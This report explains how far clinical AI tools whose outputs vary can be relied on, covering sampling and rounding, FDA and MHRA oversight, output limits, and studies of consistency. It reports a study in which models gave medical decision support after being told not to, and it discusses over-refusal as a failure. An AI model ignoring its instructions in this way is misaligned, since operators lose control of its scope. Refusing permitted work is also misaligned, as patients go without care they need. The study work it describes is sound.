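# Whether a clinical AI system can be relied on when its outputs are not fully predictable

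## What relying on an unpredictable clinical system means

A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to help diagnose, treat, monitor or sort patients. Most older systems do one narrow job, such as outlining a tumour on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. Newer products often run on large language models, which read and write free text. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* gives two recent examples, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft preliminary X-ray findings for a radiologist to review. In 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave both its Breakthrough designation, which helps with development and review but does not authorize their sale.

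The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, defines a GenAI-enabled device as any medical device in which a generative AI model is integral to the output or function. FDA staff noted there that these devices can give different outputs for the same input, whereas people generally consider earlier AI models reproducible. A system is non-deterministic if its output can vary when the input and settings stay the same. A hospital can test a function in ordinary software and expect it to keep working the same way, but it has to decide whether to rely on a non-deterministic system when nobody can be sure what it will output next.

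A hypothetical clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a month through an online portal. Of these, 200 (2%) need same-day care, for example because the patient has chest pain or a wound that has started to smell. A tool scans every message on arrival and marks the ones it classes as urgent, and staff open those first. All figures for this clinic are illustrative.

### Why two runs can differ

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, a token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>* has probability exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum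 of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*) over all tokens *j*.

Suppose the clinic's tool must answer with one word, and at a temperature of 1 it answers a certain message with "urgent" in 70% of runs and "routine" in 30%. At a temperature of 0.5 the split is about 84 to 16, and at 2 it is about 60 to 40. At zero the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer is always "urgent", except in rare near-ties, where tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the result. In longer answers a single draw can matter a good deal, because the model computes every later score from the words already written.

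A low temperature makes the tool's outputs more consistent without making them more correct. If the 70% probability had been on "routine" for a patient with chest pain, a temperature of zero would make the tool give that wrong answer every time instead of most of the time.

### Four sources of unpredictability

Random sampling is the source of unpredictability that people notice first, because anyone can see it by running the same input twice. A developer who controls the settings can also reduce it more easily than the other sources, by lowering the temperature. Three other sources remain even when the temperature is zero.

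One form of unpredictability is sensitivity to small changes in input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven consumer chatbots which of two ten-year-olds, who differed in only one demographic trait, had the higher risk of obesity. They then asked again after giving both children the same extra risk factor, such as two obese parents. They ran each prompt three times and compared the majority answers. The majority answer changed in 19.0% of comparisons when the children differed in household income, and in 52.4% when one child lived in a city and the other in the country. These percentages are not error rates, because a shared risk factor can be a good reason to change an answer, and with only three runs per prompt some of the changes may be sampling noise.

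Testers cannot try every possible input to a system that accepts open-ended text. They could try all 1,024 possible states of a form with ten tick-boxes, but a vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> different twenty-word strings. Although most of these are gibberish, the sensible ones are still far too many to test. The FDA gave the example of a chatbot that receives laboratory values, vital signs and a description of the patient's situation in a combination that may never have come up during development.

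The last source is change over time. A supplier can replace the underlying model, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists other parts that may change, including the prompts, retrieval strategy, guardrails and user interface. Wang and colleagues used the chatbots' public web pages, as a parent would, so they could not fix the temperature, and they warned that the default settings behind those pages may change without notice. A clinic that tests a tool in March may be running something different in June. Patients' complaints and the words they use to describe them also change, for example when a new virus appears.

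Making a system fully deterministic removes only the random variation between runs. Suppose the clinic replaces its tool with an older kind of classifier, which adds up weights for the words in a message and marks the message when the total reaches 0.50. The same message gets the same total on every run. But "my chest feels tight since lunch" might total 0.51 and "my chest feels a bit tight since lunch" 0.49, so the second message goes unmarked and that patient waits. Wherever the cut-off is set, messages on either side of it can differ by a word.

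Determinism also does not reduce the number of possible messages. Staff could rerun a year's messages and get identical results without learning for certain how the classifier would handle a new message. A fixed classifier is predictable in principle, since anyone can compute its verdict on a message once the message exists, but the clinic has to decide whether to rely on the classifier before that message arrives.

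### Accuracy, reliability and dependability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a set of cases. It can be badly misleading when the important cases are rare. A tool that never marked anything would be correct on 9,800 of the clinic's 10,000 messages, or 98% accurate, but would miss all 200 patients who needed to be seen that day.

Reliability is the probability that the system performs its intended purpose correctly over a stated number of uses in stated conditions. The intended purpose is what the maker says the system is for, including the patients, users and setting. Suppose the tool receives 200 urgent messages a month and has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It will miss two a month on average, and its chance of missing none in a month is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. Its reliability is therefore 99% over one urgent message but about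 13% over a month of them, so a reliability figure means very little without the number of uses it covers.

Dependability is the justified judgement that people can rely on the system for its purpose, given its reliability, the harm its errors can do and the checks around it. Two clinics could buy the same tool and rightly reach opposite judgements. One might rely on it because a nurse reads every unmarked message before closing time, so a miss delays the patient's care by only a few hours. The other might decide not to because its unmarked messages wait three days.

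None of this requires knowing a given output in advance. Nobody can name the two patients the tool will miss next month, but a clinic can plan for missed patients because, on the same assumptions, the tool would miss more than five in only about one month in sixty.

Doctors have long relied on laboratory tests in this way. If a blood test detects 95 of every 100 cases of a disease (again an illustrative figure), the laboratory cannot predict which cases it will miss. Doctors still order the test because they know roughly how often it fails and in which kinds of patients, and they can repeat it when the result does not fit the symptoms. The laboratory also runs control samples of known content to check that the instrument's readings have not shifted. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes a similar comparison by FDA staff, who point out that clinicians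 qualify without being examined on every scenario they may meet.

The comparison with laboratory tests is limited. A blood test measures one thing, and yesterday's error rate applies tomorrow because tomorrow's samples will be much like yesterday's. There is no such assurance for the message tool. The arithmetic above also assumed that misses are independent, which is reasonable for errors that come from random draws, because they scatter across patients and average out. Errors from the other sources tend to cluster. If the tool fails on a phrase common among patients who write in their second language, it will fail those patients repeatedly. If an update moves the boundary between urgent and routine, the month's misses could reach thirty, and nobody could have predicted that from the old error rate. Measured error rates can therefore justify relying on the tool only for the kinds of message,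 and the version of the tool, that the testers used.

Judging an error rate also requires a limit to compare it with. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticized the FDA for not discussing how to set the design requirements from which acceptance criteria for such devices would follow. In her view, that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and assessment methods. This is a strong objection because, without an agreed limit, readers can disagree about whether two misses in 200 are acceptable.

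### Who makes the judgement

Several bodies evaluate clinical AI, and they answer different questions. A device regulator such as the FDA decides whether a product may be sold for the purpose its maker has stated. In the European Union, much of that work falls to notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities appoint to assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The maker of such a device needs a notified body's certificate before selling it. A hospital then decides whether to use the product, for which patients, and who checks its output. Those decisions depend partly on local conditions, such as how many nurses work on a Saturday, which the regulator doesn't know even if it knows the tool's error rate.

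Independent testers supply evidence but have no power to permit or forbid anything. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could do more, such as maintain test datasets, carry out parts of an assessment or act as expert clinical judges. The device industry group AdvaMed opposed a similar idea in an earlier consultation, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. It argued that outside quality assurance laboratories might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to evaluate AI products properly.

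Many clinical products also contain a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that product makers may know little about such a model's training data or design, which makes it hard to trace an error to its cause. The FDA currently thinks evaluators should test the finished product in the form people will use, not just the foundation model.

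Some tools are never submitted to a regulator. MedTech Dive reported that the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no FDA submission before release. If the message tool fell outside the legal definition of a device, the clinic might be the only body to judge it.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

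On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Hall Render observed in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that the agency's earlier work on AI had mostly concerned predictive or adaptive machine learning. Advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025 had since taken up generative AI, and the second focused on digital mental health devices. Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) that the agency has traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but now doubts that this is practical when the range is so large. In the discussion paper, the FDA asks the public 26 questions and floats several ideas: a grid for rating risk, testing that borrows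 from how doctors qualify, and more reliance on monitoring after release.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no regulatory force. On the paper's web page, the agency says the text is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to communicate what evidence the agency will expect. It also leaves open whether its existing legal powers would be enough. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), attorneys at the law firm Covington noted that many had expected draft guidance, and warned that formal policy could be months or years away. They had in mind the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance documents following years later.

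Comments on the FDA's generative AI medical device framework closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that there were more than 500 and that they offered competing advice. Commenters included patients, care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports rating a device by how independently it acts and how much a wrong output would matter, but asks for refinements. Its letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), also warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

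Lawyers disagree about how large a change the FDA is considering. Lenz thought the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes and that only the controls after release might need new powers. According to the commentary in Mondaq, the present system would change dramatically and there would almost certainly be new legislation.

On 1 October, before the comment period had ended, the FDA published its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, on which it is taking feedback until 30 November. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming twelve months. It also plans to finish its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, which has been in draft since January 2025, so final guidance on generative AI could be a long way off even if the draft appears promptly.

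## Fixing the purpose and limiting what the system can do

Nobody can calculate a system's reliability until its intended purpose is written down. Suppose testers measured the message tool's 99% catch rate only on messages about adult patients, but 20 of the clinic's 200 urgent messages each month come from parents writing about a child. If the tool catches 99% of the 180 urgent messages about adults but only 60% of the 20 about children, it misses about ten a month instead of two. Its catch rate is 99% if its purpose is to sort messages about adults, but about 95% if its purpose is to sort all messages.

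The purpose also determines what counts as an error. Suppose a patient writes that her repeat prescription form needs a signature by this evening. Leaving the message unmarked is correct if the tool's purpose is to find patients who need care the same day, but an error if its purpose is to find anything staff must deal with that day.

### Writing a purpose that testers can check

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) divides the statement of purpose into four elements: what the device does and where it fits in a patient's care, which patients it is for, who uses it, and the environment it runs in. As a general rule, MHRA considers a statement probably unsuitable if no trial or other clinical evidence could show that the device performs well enough for its purpose.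 When a maker doesn't fully specify the patients, MHRA assumes the widest possible population and expects evidence for all of it.

The MHRA gives the example of an eye-screening product for "patients with diabetes", though its maker trained it only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The agency's improved statement names those patients, limits the task to helping identify stage 1 diabetic retinopathy (early eye damage from diabetes), and specifies trained optometrists and compatible scanners. It also requires the software to detect at least 97% of people who have the condition (sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 88% of those who don't (specificity).

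MHRA expects the description of function to cover inputs and outputs. For software that runs on a language model these deserve entries of their own, because the model will otherwise accept and produce almost any text. A statement for the message tool might read:

| Part | Message tool (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark messages that need same-day care under the clinic's written triage rules |
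| Patients | Registered patients aged 18 or over, writing about themselves |
| Users | Reception staff and triage nurses who have completed the clinic's training |
| Setting | The clinic's online portal, during opening hours |
| Inputs | Typed English text, without photographs or attachments |
| Permitted outputs | "Urgent", "routine" or "cannot classify" |
| What happens next | A nurse opens "urgent" and "cannot classify" messages within 30 minutes; staff read the rest before closing time |

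Testers can use each row to decide what to include. "Typed English text" covers people writing in their second language, so the test messages must include some of theirs. Tests must also reflect the intended users. In another MHRA example, a maker wants family doctors to use its software to look for gall bladder cancer, but has tested it only on ultrasound images that specialists took at one leading centre. The maker has to run a new study with family doctors and narrow the age range, which delays authorization by two years.

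### How the purpose slips

Scope drift happens when a system's behaviour, or people's use of it, moves beyond the intended purpose. Suppose the clinic lets its tool reply to patients. One patient asks when the clinic closes, then whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets, then whether her chest tightness can wait until Monday. The tool started by giving her information and is now directing her care. Mondaq (2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to assess such conversations over realistic sequences of messages, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes any difference. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, interprets the FDA as having already decided that it does not (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

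Users also apply tools to tasks outside their intended purpose. The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI noted that the widely available models were not designed or regulated for healthcare.

A model may answer requests even when its instructions forbid it. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether they could get two popular models to give the kind of decision support that would normally make software a medical device. Both models readily did so across a range of scenarios. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so even after being told not to, most often in simulated emergencies.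 Because the researchers set out to induce this behaviour, the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a written instruction as a reliable limit.

Makers can also widen the purpose themselves by adding features or making bolder claims. MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A product that only summarises the conversation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. It becomes one if the maker adds an "insights" option that suggests diagnoses, regardless of any disclaimer, or if the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis, even without changing the software.

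People disagree about how far actual use should define a tool's intended purpose. The MHRA holds that misuse and unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose, although makers must design products to behave consistently with the stated one. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring patients, and that the FDA should step in. Under the MHRA's position, makers don't have to answer for everything a user might type, but they could also disclaim a use they fully expect. The legal answer matters less to a clinic deciding whether to rely on a tool, because an error rate measured for the stated purpose doesn't apply to uses outside it.

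### The MHRA workshop on scope

On 5 February 2026, the MHRA held a workshop on these problems as part of AI Airlock, its programme for examining regulatory questions using real products. Clinicians, companies, regulators, academics and patient representatives discussed two products that use language models. TORTUS drafts clinical notes from consultations, and its maker wanted to know when drafting notes would become decision support. Numan's health coach, Nu, was a wellness tool, and the company planned to add explanations of users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the limit of what counts as a wellness tool once it began interpreting an individual's medical data.

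The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records that delegates found the existing rules complex and outdated for software that keeps changing. They could not tell, for instance, whether telling a user she is anaemic counts as diagnosis when telling her she has low iron may not. They felt that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. That distinction is weak from a safety point of view, because a frightened patient may act on either sentence and a maker could add "may" to every output without making them more accurate.

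Delegates had a stronger case for rejecting disclaimers as protection. They recommended that makers build in technical limits, such as restricting responses to predefined uses, disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, and telling users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. They also wanted makers to check customer reviews for signs of unintended use and avoid names such as "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools. They suggested that MHRA set clearer thresholds for diagnosis and provide a way to report devices that people use outside their scope. Makers of borderline products could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device.

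The workshop report collects informed opinions, some from companies with a stake in the rules, and is not MHRA policy. Nobody tested whether the recommended limits work.

### Designs that limit the output

In its 2026 guidance, the MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest form of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to change the design first. Four designs are common, and they differ in which errors remain.

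The simplest limit is a fixed set of output categories. If each label is a single token, the software can set the probability of every other token to zero before the random draw and rescale the label probabilities to total 100%. Suppose the model gives "urgent" 42%, "routine" 18% and all other tokens 40%. With only those two labels allowed, "urgent" becomes 70% and "routine" 30%. The tool can no longer output an invented drug dose or give advice, and testers can mark every output right or wrong. It can still choose the wrong label or choose differently on another run. The restriction may also hide a warning, because the 40% on other tokens could mean the message fits neither label. That is one reason to include a "cannot classify" label, though the model won't always choose it when it should.

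Retrieval suits tools that have to answer in sentences. The software searches a library of approved documents, adds the most relevant passages to the model's input and instructs the model to answer from them. The answer then depends less on what the model learned in training, and staff can check it against the source. But the search may find the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one or add to it. A correct passage can also be wrong for the patient, as when a leaflet on sprains recommends ibuprofen to someone who already takes a blood thinner. A stricter version shows the approved passage word for word, which prevents misquotation, but the software may still choose an unsuitable passage.

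Filters check the text going into or out of the tool. An input filter might divert messages about children, and an output filter might block any reply that contains a dose. Filters catch only the problems somebody thought to look for, and they also make mistakes. Suppose the clinic receives 500 messages a month about children and its filter diverts 95% of them to staff. The other 25 still reach the tool. If the filter also diverts 2% of the 9,500 messages from adults, staff get another 190 that the tool should have handled. A second filter might catch some of the 25, but not if it looks for the same words and misses the same messages.

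The most restrictive design for a tool that talks to patients uses the language model only to hold the conversation and turn the patient's words into entries, such as a glucose reading or a symptom. A fixed protocol then makes the clinical decision from those entries, so the same entries always lead to the same decision and the model cannot invent a treatment. However, if the model records the wrong entry, the protocol will reach the wrong decision even though it follows its rules correctly.

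### The UpDoc clearance

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an insulin-management app, on 23 December 2025 (K253281). UpDoc's maker used the 510(k) route, which requires showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison product was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator. UpDoc is available only on prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes.

A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice or text. The app works out the next instruction "based solely on a treatment protocol" the clinician defined. By default, it can change a dose by no more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't list, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

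The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service as parts of the same cloud application. The agency approved a plan for future changes that requires the company to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The company submitted tests of software, cybersecurity and usability but no clinical tests. The FDA's documents don't include data on how often the system records a reading or symptom correctly during the conversation.

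That accuracy matters a great deal for this design. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main risk is now that the model will extract or pass on the wrong facts, rather than invent a dose. Suppose a patient on 20 units says "one eighteen" and the system records 180 instead of 118. Because 180 is above a target range of 80 to 130 and 118 is within it, the protocol could raise a dose that needed no change. The 20% limit would hold the new dose to 24 units, but three such increases in a row would bring it to about 35 unless the clinician's maximum stopped it sooner. A glucose meter that sends readings directly to the app avoids this error. The model still has to identify symptoms from what the patient says, and if it fails to record "I've been shaky in the mornings" as a symptom, the lock won't engage.

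Sources disagree on whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance of the first software device to use patient-facing large language models. But in September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, citing a health department spokesperson who said the FDA had not authorized a generative AI-enabled device. The clearance documents don't settle this because they never mention a language model. Innolitics first said the announcement might refer to a newer clearance, but by August it was treating K253281 as the clearance UpDoc had announced.

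The most likely explanation is that the two sides are counting different things. The FDA counts only devices in which generative AI is integral, and it may not consider a model integral if it only collects data for a dose calculator. This is an inference that the agency has not confirmed in these documents. Either way, the clearance is not evidence that the FDA would accept insulin doses chosen by a language model. UpDoc's announcement also describes a wider platform that helps with laboratory orders, which the cleared indications don't mention.

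### What tight limits cost

Limits exclude some requests that the tool could have handled. The filter described above diverts 665 messages a month to the clinic's staff, who need about 11 hours to read them at a minute each. The 190 messages diverted by mistake take about three of those hours. Around four of the 190 are urgent, and if staff leave diverted messages until last, the filter delays care for patients whose urgent messages the tool would probably have caught.

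According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposed tests of whether a device stays within its scope would count excessive refusal as a failure, and the agency would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm. UpDoc's lock has a similar trade-off. It prevents a dose increase in someone who may be seriously ill, but a patient with a harmless rash that the protocol doesn't list gets the same lock and the same instruction to seek medical attention.

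Refusals may also drive people elsewhere. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that strong limits would make regulated tools less attractive, and that patients would turn to general-purpose chatbots without such limits. In that case, a safer device could leave some patients worse off. The delegates said unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice, but they didn't explain how anyone would enforce this. If a nurse is available, a clinic can put the patient through to them when the tool refuses, which gives the patient less reason to ask a chatbot.

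## Measuring how much the outputs vary

Once the clinic has limited its tool to a few labels, testers can check how often the same message gets the same label. Repeatability is the agreement between outputs when testers run the same case again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement when they run it under different conditions stated in advance, such as reworded instructions.

Studies of clinical language models often don't measure how much the outputs vary. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of language models in tumour boards, the meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Only nine of the studies sent identical queries more than once, and only three fully reported settings such as the temperature. In one study, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across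 repeats, while in another all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. Both models are now old and the studies covered different cancers, so these figures can't rank the models, but they show that consistency can differ widely between setups.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software makes no random draw, the scores can change slightly between runs. This happens because computers round as they add, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then adds the second 4 and gets 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, but they do a huge number of additions for every token.

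The order changes because servers save time by processing several users' requests in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The company's engineers got identical results every time they repeated one calculation on the same data, but the result for the same item changed when they changed the batch size. A message may therefore get slightly different scores on a busy morning than at midnight. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

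Small changes in the scores affect the output only when two tokens nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead, and the two answers diverged from there.

One study tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always choosing the most probable next token. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, which need less rounding, its accuracy didn't vary at all. The accuracy of the two models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than two points even at 16 bits. Reasoning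 models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an early change can alter everything that follows.

These were small models from 2025 or earlier and the problems weren't medical, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a clinical tool. It also depends on whether the tool writes out its reasoning before giving a label, because rounding can then change any of several hundred tokens before the label instead of only the label itself.

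### What a hospital can fix

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep the model file, software, prompt and processors the same and process one request at a time. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested this setup with two small models on a single graphics processor. At a temperature of zero, they ran 12 combinations of model, prompt and random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws) 20 times each, and every combination gave 20 identical texts. When they repeated the test while the server handled up to three other requests, four of the 12 combinations gave two or three different texts. For one of these, a question about a deteriorating patient, all the versions recommended the same action but differed in wording and in the type of shock given as the cause. The output never varied for a prompt that asked only for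 a number from a note.

Processing requests one at a time is slower. On that server, four requests took 21.9 seconds one after another, compared with 8.3 seconds together. At the slower rate, the clinic's 10,000 messages a month would take about 15 hours of computing, which is well within one server's capacity. A hospital group with a million messages a month would need more than two such servers. An alternative to processing requests singly is to use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In an OpenAI forum thread about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a user reported that this raised the time for one task from 26 to 42 seconds.

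Replacing hardware can bring the variation back. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that outputs can differ between processor types and when a model runs on a different number of processors. This complicates regression tests, in which developers rerun old cases after changing the software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these tests assume the same prompt always gives the same output. If a case gets a new answer after an update, the cause may be the update or a different batch.

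Testers who want to know how much a tool's outputs vary should let the random seed change between runs. Five runs with the same seed mostly repeat a single draw, so they agree even if the model gives "urgent" only a 60% chance.

A hospital that uses a supplier's hosted model controls much less. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-5.5 through its public website in May 2026. The site didn't disclose the exact model version or the temperature. The first run was finished by 28 May, and two repeats followed on 30 and 31 May. If OpenAI had updated the model between runs, the study could not have reliably separated the effect of the update from ordinary random variation. A hospital can ask its supplier for a fixed, named version and for notice before any change.

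### Scoring the consistency of meaning

Two free-text answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so counting identical texts overstates the variation. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes four scores that avoid this, using the definitions in the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more consistency.

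The semantic repeatability score measures how similar in meaning a model's outputs are across repeated runs. Testers run one case *R* times with the same model, prompt and settings, then remove filler words such as "the" from the outputs. A separate embedding model converts each output into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Testers average it over all *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs of runs to get *S*, and the score is (*S* + 1)/2. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, *S* is 0.90 and the score is 0.95. The rescaling makes low values look better than they are, because outputs with an average similarity of zero still score 0.5.

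The internal repeatability score measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At each position in the text, testers keep the *k* most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities *p* to total 1, and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and log<sub>2</sub> *k*, its maximum, when all *k* are equally likely. Testers average the entropy over the positions in each run, then over all runs, to get *H*. The score is 1 − *H*/log<sub>2</sub> *k*.

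This score can be high despite serious uncertainty. Shyr and colleagues used *k* = 30, for which the maximum entropy is about 4.9. If the message tool outputs one label and gives "urgent" and "routine" a 50% probability each, the entropy is 1 and the score is about 0.80. The problem is worse in longer answers. If an answer has 200 tokens, of which 199 are certain and one is equally likely to be either of two drugs, the score is about 0.999.

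To measure reproducibility, testers repeat the test with *P* different prompts. For the semantic reproducibility score, they average the vectors from all the runs of each prompt, calculate the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts, then average and rescale as before. Averaging the runs first separates the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. The internal reproducibility score is 1 − *D*/log<sub>2</sub> *k*, where *D* is the average absolute difference in mean entropy between pairs of prompts. This score compares only how uncertain the model is under each prompt, not which answers it favors. If the model gives "urgent" 70% and "routine" 30% under one prompt, and the reverse under another, the entropies are equal and the score is 1.

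Shyr and colleagues applied the scores to 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, rewritten without multiple-choice options, and 90 unpublished cases from a network for undiagnosed diseases. They tested three models that are now old: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B. They used five prompts, each for a different style of reasoning, such as intuitive or Bayesian (updating probabilities as evidence comes in). They ran every combination of prompt, model and question or case 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, which produced 912,000 answers.

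Consistency depended on the combination of model, prompt and cases. For example, ChatGPT-4's answers were more consistent in meaning with the Bayesian prompt, and scores varied less on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets.

Consistency mostly was not associated with accuracy. For four of the five prompts, repeatability scores did not differ significantly between the questions ChatGPT-4 got right and those it got wrong. With the intuitive prompt, correct answers had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility had no significant association with accuracy either. The researchers could test this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, using doctors' verdicts from an earlier study, and the weaknesses of the scores may have hidden a relationship. Even so, the result is a good reason not to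 treat a high consistency score as evidence that a tool's answers are correct.

### Comparing orders

Some clinical AI systems act as agents, looking up records and sending orders as well as writing text. Developers usually test them on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks each marked pass or fail. Bellibatlu and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, and compared the orders an agent sent as well as its pass or fail results. They used 50 tasks, ten from each of the five types that can involve writing to the record, such as recording a blood pressure, referring a patient, or ordering magnesium if the last blood level was recent and low.

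Each task was run five times with identical inputs, using two models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total. Two runs counted as different if their orders differed in content or destination, or if only one run sent an order. The table includes only tasks in which the model sent an order at least once in five runs.

| Difference across five identical runs | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
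|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders differed in any way | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 43 of 43 |
| Some runs sent an order, others sent none | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 26 of 43 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 12 of 43 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 28 of 43 |
| Pass or fail result changed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 21 of 43 |
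| Average share of run pairs that disagreed | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

The last row, the share of disagreeing pairs, is the best one to compare with other studies because it doesn't grow just because each task is run more times. The other rows count a task if its outputs differed even once, so ten runs instead of five could raise those counts but not lower them.

Some differences were clinically serious. In one task, Llama recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, then as 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, then as 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run prescribed a gram and another recorded an observation instead. Differences in address also mattered, because when the researchers sent an identical order to two addresses on the record server, it created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark doesn't carry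 out orders, and it had returned a success message to the agent for both addresses.

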